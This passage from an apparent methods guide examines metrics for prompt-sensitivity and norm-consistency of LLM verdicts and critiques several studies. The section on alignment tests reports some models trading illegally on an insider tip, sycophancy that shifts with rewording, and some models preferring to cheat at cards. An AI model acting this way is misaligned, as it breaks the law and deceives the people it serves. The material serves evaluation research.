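The table compares these figures with two alternatives. In the column for verdict labels, similarity is 1 if two outputs give the same verdict and 0 if they don't. The last column adds differences of style, explained below. All the figures use the compliance rates as exact probabilities.

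| Quantity (invented data) | Verdict labels | Embeddings | Embeddings with style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity within wording 1 | 0.82 | 0.982 | 0.786 |
| Similarity within wording 5 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Similarity between wordings 1 and 5 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Total dispersion, all five wordings | 0.32 | 0.032 | 0.226 |
| Between-wording dispersion | 0.048 | 0.0048 | 0.0038 |
| Between-wording share | 15% | 15% | 1.7% |

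Compliance falls from 90% to 50% between wordings 1 and 5, but the stability score falls by only 0.032. Over all five wordings, the average similarity is 0.973 within wordings and 0.967 across them. A tester with a cut-off of 0.9 would pass this model and almost any other. Even a model that always complied under one wording and always violated the norm under another would score 1 within each wording and 0.9 across the two.

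The score also doesn't show which advice is more common. A wording with a compliance rate of 10% would have the same stability (0.982) as wording 1.

The between-wording share is more useful here. It is 15%, the same as for the verdicts, because the high similarity shrinks the within-wording and between-wording parts by the same factor. For the same reason, a permutation test using MMD would give the same p-value for these embeddings as for the labels.

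But this only holds if the embeddings encode nothing except the verdict. Real answers also differ in length, order, tone and choice of detail. To represent this, let each embedding be √0.8 times the verdict vector plus √0.2 times a style vector. The style vector has length 1, is orthogonal to the verdict vectors, and varies independently from answer to answer with an average of zero. The advice changes exactly as much as before, but the total dispersion rises to 0.226, nearly all of it due to style, and the wording's share falls to about 2%.

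A shift with a share of 2% may still be detectable, depending on how many independent directions style varies in, which the tester will rarely know. With cosine similarity as the kernel, MMD² between wordings 1 and 5 is 0.032 without the style vectors and 0.026 with them. If style varies in several hundred independent directions, its effects nearly cancel in the averages, and with 20 answers per wording they add an error of only about 0.001. If style varies in only one direction, such as long answers against short ones, the error is about 0.028, slightly larger than the 0.026 being measured.

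Using a maximum instead of an average does not help much. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a measure for image encoders, the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the vectors. In the invented data without style, that radius is the same for wordings 1 and 5 because a single violating answer determines it.

### Checking an encoder on known pairs

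How often encoders fail in this way depends on the similarity they assign to opposite answers. Chen and colleagues use the pair "I agree with the statement" and "I do not agree with the statement" to argue that embeddings are a better guide to meaning than token distributions. They do not report the pair's cosine similarity, so the example does not show that their encoder separates the two sentences. Rauba and colleagues assume that if people judge two pairs of answers equally similar, the distance between embeddings is the same for both pairs. A negation that reverses the advice but barely changes the embedding would violate this assumption.

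None of these studies reports similarity scores for answers that differ only in a negation or a number. The tester can measure these in a few minutes by encoding pairs such as "Avoid it" and "Don't avoid it", or "Take 200 mg" and "Take 2,000 mg", along with some pairs of paraphrases. If the pairs that differ in meaning score as high as the paraphrases, the encoder is unsuitable for measuring changes in advice.

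If there is a clear gap, the tester can use it to put the stability score on a meaningful scale. This takes a small labelled sample of real answers, from which the tester computes the average similarity of pairs with the same verdict and of pairs with opposite verdicts:

rescaled stability = (stability − opposite-verdict average) / (same-verdict average − opposite-verdict average)

With the style vectors included, these averages are 0.80 and 0.72, and the stability for wording 1 rises from 0.786 to 0.82, which is exactly the rate at which two answers to wording 1 agree. In real data the match will be less exact, because style and verdict are rarely independent. For example, if a model refuses in two sentences and agrees in ten, the length of its answers varies with the verdict.

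Length is a problem in itself. As a rough model, suppose the vector for an answer is the normalised sum of one vector for each sentence, with the sentence vectors orthogonal to one another. If an answer has k sentences and one of them changes to a sentence with similarity c to the original, the similarity of the two answers is:

1 − (1 − c)/k

With c = 0.9, reversing the verdict gives 0.9 in a one-sentence answer and 0.99 in a ten-sentence answer. Encoders do not literally add up sentences, but any one sentence usually affects the vector less in a longer answer.

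Much of the remaining text may be stock phrases, which raise the stability score when answers share them, whatever the advice. Rauba and colleagues print a model's four answers to a request for heart-disease recommendations for the same patient. All four tell him to stop smoking and end by advising him to see a health professional, three in nearly the same sentence. Only two mention cholesterol-lowering medication, which is arguably the most important decision in the case. Li and colleagues found a group of generic, template-like answers that lay close together despite coming from different tasks and models.

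The raw scores also have no common scale. In the experiments by Symonov and colleagues, average similarity ranged from 0.99 for repeated runs to 0.83 for restructured instructions. In those by Li and colleagues, the most stable model averaged 0.58. A score of 0.8 would be the worst result in the first study and by far the best in the second. The encoder is not the only reason for the gap, since the studies used different models and tasks, but a cut-off from one study still cannot be applied in another.

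### The same answers under four encoders

Rauba and colleagues tested the effect of the encoder by repeating the persona study described earlier with four encoders. In that study, a role such as "Act as a doctor" precedes a healthcare question. The figures are the JS effect sizes for five of the eight roles, and an asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

| Role | Ada | Jasper | Stella | Kalm |
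|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.21 | 0.07* | 0.07* | 0.03* |
| Medical supervisor | 0.17 | 0.09* | 0.08* | 0.05* |
| Comedian | 0.24 | 0.36* | 0.31* | 0.23* |
| Robot from the future | 0.26* | 0.04* | 0.04* | 0.05* |
| Child | 0.33* | 0.48* | 0.41* | 0.35* |

None of the four medical roles had a significant effect with Ada, the OpenAI encoder used for most of their experiments, but all four did with each of the other three encoders. The Ada column is identical to the results for GPT-3.5 in the main study, where the lack of an effect from medical roles was evidence that larger models are robust. With any of the other encoders, the same test would have been evidence against that conclusion.

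Rauba and colleagues call the effects of the creative roles consistent across encoders in their summary table, but in the main text they call the results generally sensitive to the encoder. The figures fit the second description better. "Child" has the largest effect with every encoder, which gives the first description some support. But "comedian" comes second with three encoders and only fourth with Ada, where its effect is not significant. "Robot from the future" has a larger effect than "doctor" with Ada and a smaller one with Jasper and Stella.

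A significant result with Jasper does not show that the medical advice changed. The role may have changed only the phrasing, which an encoder sensitive to small differences in phrasing will detect. Someone would have to read or label the answers to find out whether the advice changed.

Testers can usually afford to use more than one encoder. Rauba and colleagues estimated that, at January 2025 prices, embedding the texts for 50,000 perturbations, at 200 tokens each, would cost between $2 and $13. The tester should still choose a main encoder in advance and report the others as checks, since otherwise they could easily pick the one with the most convenient result.

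### BERTScore as an alternative

BERTScore, introduced earlier as a check on reworded prompts, can also compare answers. It matches texts token by token instead of compressing each answer into one vector.

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) uses BERTScore to study models that advise a president during a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait. Its inconsistency score is 1 minus the rescaled BERTScore, so identical answers score 0 and unrelated ones score about 1.

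Shrivastava and colleagues first checked that the inconsistency score reflects differences in meaning. GPT-4o mini wrote answers of four lengths to every question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It then edited its answers in several ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average inconsistency of 0.08, reordering the text gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the form gave 0.37. Based on these averages, the researchers took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning.

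This check is better than most studies offer, but it does not cover the failure described above. In the printed examples of changed meaning, the edits replace many words at once, and none reverses an answer by adding a single "not". For example, one edit changes archaeologists who do fieldwork and analyse artefacts into ones who do laboratory experiments and study modern technology. Shrivastava and colleagues cite an analysis by Hanna and Bojar, who found BERTScore less sensitive to small errors when two texts have similar words or style.

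The check also added one irrelevant sentence to the end of an answer, and this affected the score less when the answer was longer. The paper reasonably treats this as expected behaviour. But one sentence of dangerous advice would also affect the score less in a long, otherwise sensible answer.

The opposite error is also possible. The synonym test compares a text with a lightly edited copy of itself, whereas two sampled answers are written separately and may share little wording even if they recommend the same thing. A score above 0.25 could therefore reflect different phrasing or different details. In one pair of GPT-4 answers with a score of 0.73, both recommend diplomacy through the United Nations and stronger defences for the fleet, and neither recommends an attack. They differ on specifics, such as withdrawing a damaged ship or setting up a hotline. A planner would call these different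 plans, but someone worried about escalation might see little difference between them.

In the main experiment, five models each gave 400 answers at temperature 1 (20 simulations of 20 answers each), and all five averaged well above the scores that synonyms or reordering produced. To measure the effect of wording, Shrivastava and colleagues wrote two alternatives for every bullet point in the prompt, assembled 20 equivalent prompts from them, and took one greedy answer to each. They left out Claude 3.5 Sonnet because its output was not guaranteed to be deterministic at temperature 0.

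For three of the remaining four models, rewording at temperature 0 caused about as much inconsistency as resampling the same prompt at temperature 0.2, and for GPT-4 it caused less. At the default temperature of 1, sampling noise was clearly larger than the effect of rewording in all four. In the detailed results, the abstract's claim that equivalent prompt variations can cause more inconsistency than temperature sampling for most models holds only for sampling at very low temperatures, or for larger changes to the prompt, such as a different crisis with different countries.

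The answer format can also change how consistent a model appears. GPT-4 was the least consistent of the five models in free text, but among the most consistent when the researchers asked for a ranking of 19 fixed options, from a diplomatic visit to a full nuclear attack. It is unclear from the two scores whether GPT-4 had stable preferences that it expressed in varied ways, or whether the fixed list hid real differences between its plans.

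### Clustering by mutual entailment

Both kinds of embedding measure treat similarity as a matter of degree. Shrivastava and colleagues also use a method from Kuhn and others that sorts answers into clusters with the same meaning. An NLI model, of the kind used earlier to check prompts, compares two answers at a time, and they go into the same cluster if each entails the other. The tester can then ignore differences within a cluster.

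If p(c) is the share of answers in cluster c, *semantic entropy* is the entropy of those shares:

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Suppose the clustering is perfect and puts the invented answers into two groups, compliant and violating. Semantic entropy is then clearly different for the two wordings, at 0.33 nats for wording 1 and 0.69 for wording 5. But like any entropy, it would stay the same if the shares of compliant and violating answers were swapped. A better way to compare wordings is to cluster all the answers together and then compute a distance between the wordings' cluster shares. The total variation distance between wordings 1 and 5 would be 0.4, as it was for the labels.

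Shrivastava and colleagues tried a version of this and abandoned it. Their score was the share of answer pairs that fall in different clusters, which would be 0.19 for wording 1 and 0.53 for wording 5. On their own data, the score was so high for every model that it could not distinguish between them. Each answer had several sentences, and nearly every answer included a detail that the others lacked. "Avoid it, because it can cause bleeding" does not follow from "Avoid it unless your doctor agrees", so a strict test puts them in different clusters. If all 20 answers end up in clusters of their own, semantic entropy is ln 20, about 3.0 nats, for every wording.

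They then relaxed the rule to require entailment in at least one direction and no contradiction. This change made little difference because the NLI model classified most pairs as neutral, meaning neither answer entailed or contradicted the other.

A relaxed rule can also cause the opposite error, by merging answers that disagree. "Talk to your doctor" follows from both "Don't take it, and talk to your doctor" and "A low dose is fine, but talk to your doctor". To save time, the method compares each new answer with only one member of a cluster. If that member is "Talk to your doctor", both of the other answers can join the cluster, even though they give opposite advice. A different processing order might separate them, so testers who use a relaxed rule should shuffle the answers and check that the clusters stay the same.

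Mutual entailment is therefore best suited to answers of a sentence or less. For longer answers, the tester can ask the model under test for a one-sentence conclusion, but that changes the prompt and may change the advice. Alternatively, the tester can shorten the answers after the model has written them.

### Comparing extracted claims

In this approach, an LLM lists the separate claims in each answer, and software or a person then compares the lists. An answer about ibuprofen might contain four claims: avoid the drug, it raises the risk of bleeding, ask a doctor, and consider paracetamol. Comparing claims removes the effect of stock phrases and word order, and it makes a negated claim easier to detect because the claim is no longer surrounded by a hundred unchanged words.

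Counting shared claims can still rate answers with opposite advice as more similar than answers with the same advice. Suppose one answer says to avoid ibuprofen and makes three other claims. A second answer says ibuprofen is fine but makes the same three other claims, so the two share three of five distinct claims, an overlap of 0.6. A third answer also says to avoid ibuprofen, but its other three claims are about ulcers, kidney damage and dosage. It shares only one of seven distinct claims with the first answer, an overlap of 0.14.

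The tester can avoid this by deciding in advance which claim matters and extracting only that one. In the running example, the tester would check whether the answer advises against ibuprofen unless a doctor agrees. Comparing the extracted claims by embedding, as Bonagiri and colleagues do with their rules of thumb, avoids the dilution that long answers cause, but embeddings still handle negation poorly. Giving each claim a yes-or-no label avoids both problems.

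The extraction step can also introduce errors. The LLM may drop a qualifier such as "unless your doctor has approved it", or turn a cautious suggestion into a firm recommendation. If it reversed the verdict in 5% of answers at random, the compliance rate for wording 1 would appear to be 0.86 instead of 0.9, while wording 5 would stay at 0.5, so the gap between them would shrink from 0.40 to 0.36. The noise floor for wording 1 would rise from 0.18 to 0.24, although the model's answers were the same. If the extractor makes more mistakes on some wordings than on others, for instance because a leading question produces more hedged answers, its errors can look like an effect of the wording. A person should therefore check a sample of extracted claims from every wording, not just from the original.

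## Norm-consistency: whether answers keep to the same rule

Testers compute norm-consistency from verdict labels, which record only the advice in an answer, not its style, length or stock phrases. The measure therefore avoids the main weakness of embeddings, but the result depends heavily on how the tester words the norm and defines the categories.

### From a written norm to a table of verdicts

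1. Write down the norm, with its exceptions, before collecting any answers. In the running example, the answer must advise against ibuprofen unless a doctor agrees.
2. Define the verdict categories and settle the borderline cases. "Ask your doctor" on its own neither warns the user nor approves the drug, so the tester must decide whether it complies, violates the norm or belongs in a third category, "no verdict".
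3. Label every answer without looking at the wording that produced it. Someone who has just read "Surely it's fine" may judge the reply more harshly. At least two people should label a shared sample, so that the tester can see how often they agree.
4. Count the verdicts for each wording and compare the distributions, using repeated answers to the same wording as the baseline. The distances and permutation tests described earlier all work on these counts.

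Which models look safe can depend on how their decisions are categorized. The benchmark *GAIN* (2026) sets a stated norm against a business goal and classifies each decision as complying, deviating or escalating (handing the decision to someone else). With no added pressure, people complied in 71.8% of cases, while GPT-4.1-mini escalated in 79.8%. A count of compliance alone would group GPT-4.1-mini with Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Phi-4, which complied in 1.6% to 26.0% of cases. But those three models broke the norm in 68% to 76% of cases, while GPT-4.1-mini broke it in at most about 20%.

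Counting or excluding refusals also changes the results. In the home surveillance study, GPT-4 refused to answer 2,246 of the 2,784 times Jain and colleagues asked it whether someone should call the police. It said yes 109 times, which is 4% of all requests but 20% of those it answered. They left the refusals out, partly because a user could get round them by asking again. They kept the ambiguous answers from Gemini and Claude because these contained judgments about the video. Both decisions are defensible, but readers need to know about them to interpret the percentages.

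### Compliance, agreement of verdicts and agreement of principles

People use "consistent" for three quantities that can move independently.

The *compliance rate* is the share of answers that follow the norm. It averages 0.8 in the invented data.

*Verdict agreement* is the probability that two answers to different wordings get the same label. It equals 1 minus the expected disagreement calculated earlier. In the invented data, it averages 0.67 over the ten pairs of wordings, compared with 0.73 for two answers to the same wording.

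Verdict agreement between wordings is hard to interpret without the agreement within each wording, because it also depends on the compliance rate. A model that complied 95% of the time under every wording would have an agreement of 0.905, and one that complied 60% of the time would have 0.52, even though wording doesn't affect either model's compliance rate.

*Principle agreement* is the extent to which the answers rest on the same rule. Suppose half of the compliant answers in the invented data warn about bleeding, and the other half claim that blood thinners stop all painkillers from working. The verdicts are the same, but the first principle would allow paracetamol and the second would rule it out.

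In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) looked for contradictions of this kind. They told three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters to adopt one ethical stance, such as utilitarianism, and gave each model three versions of a moral question. AI agents and human annotators then translated every answer into modal logic, a notation with symbols for what is obligatory, permissible or forbidden. For each question, the researchers compared the three sets of statements in pairs. The share of pairs with a contradiction ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the stance and the scenario.

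The study's design makes it hard to attribute these contradictions to the wording. Nokhiz and colleagues collected one answer per version, so they could not separate the effect of rewording from sampling noise. They also varied the question to bring out slightly different moral tensions, and some of those variations may justify a different answer.

### Action probabilities across question forms

An influential early measure compares verdicts but not the reasons for them. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 28 models on 1,367 moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. Every scenario was asked in six forms, which combined three question templates with two orders of the actions.

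Let z(x) be scenario x in question form z. The *action likelihood* of action a is the total probability of all the answers that choose it:

p(a | z(x)) = Σ over answers s that choose a of p(s | z(x))

Scherrer and colleagues estimated this by sampling five or ten answers per form at temperature 1 and using matching rules to assign each answer to an action. Averaging over the forms gives the *marginal action likelihood*, p̄. Two further numbers describe how the forms differ. *QF-E* is the average entropy within a question form:

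QF-E = average over z of H( p(· | z(x)) )

*QF-C*, or question-form consistency, is 1 minus the average KL divergence of each form from p̄, which is the JS divergence extended to more than two distributions:

QF-C = 1 − average over z of KL( p(· | z(x)) ‖ p̄ )

The entropy of p̄ equals QF-E + (1 − QF-C). These two terms are the within-wording and between-wording parts of the entropy, analogous to the same split of variance. With base-2 logarithms, the invented data give 0.72 = 0.63 + 0.10 (after rounding), so QF-C is 0.90.

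Scherrer and colleagues set thresholds of 0.7 for QF-E, roughly an 80/20 split between the actions, and 0.6 for QF-C. By these standards the invented model is both certain and consistent, despite wording 5. A model that always complied under four wordings and always violated the norm under the fifth would have the same average compliance but a QF-C of only 0.28, because QF-C is much more sensitive to complete reversals than to partial ones.

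Small samples also lower QF-C. If a model chose between two actions at random under all six forms, wording would have no effect, but with five answers per form the expected QF-C would be about 0.86 instead of 1.

The survey's main contribution was to distinguish two reasons a model's verdict can vary. On scenarios where one action was clearly right, OpenAI's smallest models, such as text-ada-001, were certain under each form of the question but often changed their choice when the order of the options or the template changed. Google's and BigScience's smallest models were uncertain under every form but fairly consistent between forms. These models are obsolete, but the two patterns still can't be told apart from a flip rate without a noise floor.

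### Rules of thumb and graph entropy

Bonagiri and colleagues tried to measure agreement of principles. Their metric, Semantic Graph Entropy (SaGE), has five steps.

1. An LLM, Vicuna-13b, writes five paraphrases of a moral question. A filter keeps those that stay close in meaning while using different words.
2. The model under test answers each paraphrase.
3. Vicuna reads each question with its answer and writes the rule of thumb that the answer seems to follow.
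4. An encoder converts the n rules into vectors. These are the points of a graph, and the cosine distances between them are its edges.
5. Each rule gets a weight according to its similarity to all the rules, including itself, and the entropy of those weights goes into the final score.

The formulas for the last step are:

p_i = Σ_j sim(i, j) / Σ_i Σ_j sim(i, j)

I = λ Σ p_i log p_i, where λ = Σ_i Σ_j sim(i, j) / (n(n − 1))

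SaGE = 1 − I / log n

The entropy adds little information about consistency. It is at its maximum, with each rule weighted one fifth, both when all five rules are identical and when they are unrelated, with a similarity of zero. Only λ, roughly the average similarity, differs between the two cases.

The printed formulas also don't produce the scale that Bonagiri and colleagues describe, on which higher means more consistent. The expression for I lacks the minus sign that entropy needs, so five identical rules would score 2.25. Restoring the minus sign would reverse the described scale, with five identical rules scoring −0.25 and five unrelated rules scoring 0.75. The published scores lie between 0.24 and 0.68, so the software presumably computes something else. If it multiplies λ by the normalised entropy and skips the subtraction from 1, the result is close to the embedding stability of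 the rules.

Human judgments partly support the scores. People decided whether pairs of answers to 500 selected questions were equivalent. SaGE computed on the rules had a correlation of 0.59 with their judgments, modestly higher than the 0.53 for BERTScore on the same rules. A correlation of 0.59 still leaves about two-thirds of the variance unexplained. The annotators compared answers, not rules, so their judgments don't show whether Vicuna identified the right rule.

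Extracting a rule from an answer can add content that the answer lacks. In one example in the prompt for step 3, the answer is that fighting a losing battle is never worth it. The rule given for it recommends cowardice, which the answer doesn't mention.

The ranking of models also depends on whether the tester scores answers or rules. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest SaGE score on answers, at 0.68, but it scored 0.48 on rules, behind Llama-2-13b at 0.58. The two GPT models answered only a tenth of the questions, so their scores are less certain.

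Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that moral consistency does not depend on temperature, because scores across paraphrases hardly changed as they raised it. But scores for repeated runs of the same question fell, so the gap between the two, which is the inconsistency due to wording, must have narrowed.

### Everyday dilemmas under eleven edits

The largest test of verdict stability described here is *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (March 2026), by Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva. They used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B assigned each post one of five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is too little information.

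Gemini 2.5 Flash then edited every post in eleven ways. Three were surface edits, such as adding a remark about the weather. Two changed the point of view, retelling the story in the third person or as a first-person dilemma without the forum's jargon. Six added or replaced a sentence meant to persuade, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing." The four models gave 129,156 judgments on the edited posts, and each judgment counted as a flip if it differed from the most common verdict across three runs on the original post.

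| Model | Surface edits | Persuasion | Point of view | Three runs not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use the last column as the noise floor and conclude that the 7.5% flip rate for surface edits falls largely within it. GPT-4.1 is an exception even on this comparison, because surface edits flipped its verdicts at nearly twice the noise-floor rate.

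The floor is also too high for a fair comparison. It counts a post if any of three runs disagrees, whereas a flip requires one particular run to differ from the majority. If a model wavers between two verdicts with probabilities p and 1 − p, three runs disagree with probability 3p(1 − p). One new run differs from the majority of three with probability p(1 − p)(1 + 4p(1 − p)). The first probability is 1.5 to 3 times the second, so a comparable floor would be about 3% to 6% instead of 8.3%. Surface edits therefore probably have a small effect of their own.

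Retelling the story in the third person flipped 27.3% of verdicts and retelling it in the first person flipped 21.3%, which is much too large an effect to be sampling noise. But the narrative voice may not be the cause. In the printed prompts, models judging a retold story also got different instructions and different names for the verdicts, with no mention of the forum.

Changing only the instructions had a large effect. On a sample of 1,200 original and edited posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared three structured protocols: asking for the verdict first, asking for the explanation first, and moving the instructions to the system message, where developers usually put them. Pairs of these protocols gave the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. On the unedited posts in the sample, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions changed 22.5%.

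The paper concludes that the protocol matters more than any other factor tested, but the flip rates for protocol changes and for story edits come from different mixes of cases. The protocol sample contained equal numbers of four verdicts. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed only the other party, and these flipped 8.9% of the time when the story was edited. Verdicts that blamed no one were the most fragile, at 54.0% (elsewhere the paper gives 30.2%). A balanced sample has a much higher proportion of these fragile cases, which would also change more often if the tester ran them again without changes.

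Repeated runs can identify such cases in advance. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sampled 15 verdicts for each of 200 posts and found that posts whose verdicts had higher entropy flipped more often after edits. The correlations across models range from 0.23 to 0.49 in the results section but from 0.37 to 0.71 in the abstract.

The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and there is less evidence on how newer models respond to moral paraphrases. The ten-pair test in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, described earlier, includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its confidence intervals extend roughly 20 percentage points either way.

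### Insider trading and other alignment tests

Norm-consistency can be tested on moral dilemmas, which have no agreed answer, and also where the rule is a law. In one published test, a model manages a stock portfolio for a company in trouble, receives a tip about an unannounced merger and must decide whether to trade on it. Researchers ran seven models 300 times on each of 36 rewordings of this scenario. GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 never made the illegal trade. The other four sometimes did, and Llama-3.3-70B's violation rate differed by 88.7 percentage points between the wordings with the lowest and highest rates.

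Sampling noise can't explain a gap that wide. The researchers ran the original scenario in six batches of 300 and found a much smaller spread. The range tends to grow with the number of batches, so the two spreads are not quite comparable, but even 37 batches of one wording, with a true violation rate of 50%, would be expected to span only about 12 points.

Some of the rewordings changed more than style. For example, one full rewrite made the predicted share price rise sound less dramatic, which may weaken the incentive to trade illegally. The clearest evidence comes from changing only the fictional company's name. Llama-3.3-70B traded illegally in 43.0% of runs when it worked for "Meridian Partners" and in 88.3% when it worked for "Phoenix Asset Management".

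A smaller project in 2026 applied 26 kinds of rewording to tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on 14 models. For almost all the models, rewording the prompt changed sycophancy scores more than rerunning the same prompt did. But the project found no general pattern by type of rewording or model capability, except that presenting a request as hypothetical raised sycophancy, mainly in weaker models.

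The lack of a pattern is weak evidence that none exists, because the project used only two or three base prompts per test and four answers per rewording. Four yes-or-no answers can only give a rate of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so the project could not detect a ten-point shift for any one prompt.

### How reliable normative labels are

If two people read the same answer and disagree about its verdict, some of the measured inconsistency will come from the labelling. The usual measure of their agreement is *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

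κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva needed labels for one more protocol, in which the model received the dilemma with no instructions and replied in free text. Two people labelled a sample of these replies that was weighted towards ambiguous ones.

| Categories | Observed agreement | κ |
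|---|---|---|
| Five verdicts | 66.1% | 0.57 |
| Narrator at fault or not | 88.7% | 0.76 |

With five categories, the labellers disagreed on about 34% of the replies. If each of them labelled one of two identical replies, they would record a false flip about that often. With two categories, the figure would be 11%.

GPT-4.1-mini labelled the full set of replies. In a check on 59 of them, its five-category labels matched those of the two human raters only 47.5% and 55.9% of the time. It labelled 40% of the replies "no verdict", compared with 15% to 19% for the raters. In the main results, removing the instructions appears to change 55% of verdicts, but some of those changes must come from the model's labelling errors. It agreed with the raters much better on the two-way label (κ of 0.79 to 0.90), so the two-way results are more trustworthy.

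For two categories, the effect of labelling errors is easy to calculate. If each label is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and the true disagreement is d, the measured disagreement is:

d′ = d(1 − 2e)² + 2e(1 − e)

Even if no verdict has changed, an error rate of 5% produces 9.5% disagreement. The tester can estimate e from a carefully checked sample and solve for d. This correction fails if the errors depend on the wording, which is another reason to check some answers from every wording.

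Broad categories are more reliable but miss real changes. In the Reddit data, 42% of the flips caused by edits did not change whether the narrator was judged to be at fault, such as a move from "the narrator is at fault" to "everyone is at fault". A two-way label would miss all of these. It would also change the comparison between models, since such flips made up 72% of the total for GPT-4.1 and only 22% for Qwen2.5.

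A tester can label answers in fine categories, merge the categories afterwards and publish both results with the kappa for each. The tester should choose the main version in advance, based on which distinctions would change what a user does. In the ibuprofen example, "never take it" and "don't take it unless your doctor agrees" can share a category, but "no verdict" needs its own.

### When a steady verdict is a bad sign

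As noted earlier, a model that always breaks the norm is perfectly norm-consistent. So is one that never answers, as the table shows.

| Behaviour across all wordings (invented) | Complies | Violates | No verdict | Verdict agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always warns | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Always approves | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Always declines to answer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Running example | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.67 |

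The model in the running example has the worst agreement but is much safer than the model that always approves. Real models can also favour the wrong action across question forms. In the survey by Scherrer and colleagues, at least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred to cheat in a card game by dealing themselves better cards from the bottom of the deck.

The remedy is to report the compliance rate next to the agreement, with refusals in a separate column. How the tester codes refusals also affects the consistency score. Scherrer and colleagues assigned a likelihood of 0.5 to each action when a model gave no valid answer to a question form. Under that rule, a model that never answered would get a perfect QF-C of 1. Its QF-E would also be 1, the maximum, so a reader of both numbers could at least tell that the model had no clear preference.

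Agreement rates also don't show the direction of change. Across all the protocol changes in the Reddit study, 1,715 verdicts changed from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and only 395 changed the other way. A company that monitored only the flip rate could therefore redesign its prompt and make its model more lenient without noticing. A table counting the changes between each pair of verdicts, in each direction, would reveal this.

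Incompatible reasons are harder to detect, because the stated reason may not be what produced the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that explanations shifted along with the verdicts, and they regard these explanations as rationalisations. Comparing stated principles is still useful, but a tester can get firmer evidence by asking about a similar case where the principles lead to different verdicts, such as the paracetamol question in the ibuprofen example. This test needs only verdict labels, and it works whether or not the model's explanations are accurate.

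A more basic objection is that some verdicts should change with context. One of the persuasive edits had the narrator admit, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way". This is new evidence about the narrator's conduct, so a sensible judge might assign more blame. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept this and treat their persuasion results separately from edits that should not change the verdict. Another shift is harder to defend. When a narrator who had questioned his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea wrote "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him.

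*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* also presented ten scenarios in three demographic versions each. DeepSeek-V3.1's verdict varied between versions in three of the ten scenarios when it answered immediately and in one when it reasoned first. This variation is inconsistent only if the norm doesn't allow the demographic detail to matter. Age, for example, is relevant to a patient's drug dose but rarely to whether someone broke a promise.

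The tester can account for context by writing the norm as a conditional rule that names the facts the verdict may depend on. For the ibuprofen norm, those facts are whether the user takes a blood thinner and whether a doctor has agreed. Control perturbations keep both facts the same, while target perturbations change one of them.

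## Task metrics: accuracy spread, item changes and rank stability

When questions have known right answers, the tester can score each response and see how accuracy changes with the wording. Repeating the same mistake under every wording raises verdict agreement but not accuracy. But accuracy is an average over many questions, so changes on individual questions can cancel out. It also relies on software or an LLM judge to recognise right answers, and researchers disagree about how much of the published prompt sensitivity comes from scoring mistakes.

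### Measures of spread

Benchmarks usually vary the *template*, the fixed text around each question, such as the instruction and the labels on the answer options. Let A_w be the accuracy under wording w. The table uses the compliance rates in the invented data as accuracies.

| Measure | Definition | Invented data | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | Typical distance of A_w from its average | 0.15 | Can hide one bad wording among many harmless ones |
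| Range | Highest A_w minus lowest A_w | 0.4 | Grows with the number of wordings |
| Performance drop rate | 1 − (average accuracy of perturbed wordings / accuracy of the original) | 14% | Depends on which wording is the original |

If the accuracies follow a normal distribution, the expected range is 2.3 standard deviations with five wordings, 3.3 with twelve and 5.0 with a hundred, so published ranges are comparable only if they come from similar numbers of wordings. The standard deviation doesn't grow this way, but it still needs the correction for sampling noise described earlier.

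The performance drop rate is a relative measure, so a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 counts as 50% and a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 as 11%. If wording 5 had been the original in the invented data, the same five accuracies would give a drop rate of −75%, which is a large gain.

People who use benchmarks to choose a model often care more about the order of the models than about their scores. *Spearman's rank correlation* measures how well two wordings agree on that order. The tester ranks K models under each wording and takes d_k, the difference between the two ranks of model k:

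ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_k² / (K(K² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 if two wordings rank the models in the same order and −1 if they rank them in reverse order. With more than two wordings, the tester averages ρ over all pairs. The result depends on which models are compared. Swapping two neighbouring models gives 0.8 with four models but 0.96 with seven, so adding a few models that are far better than the rest makes the ranking look more stable.

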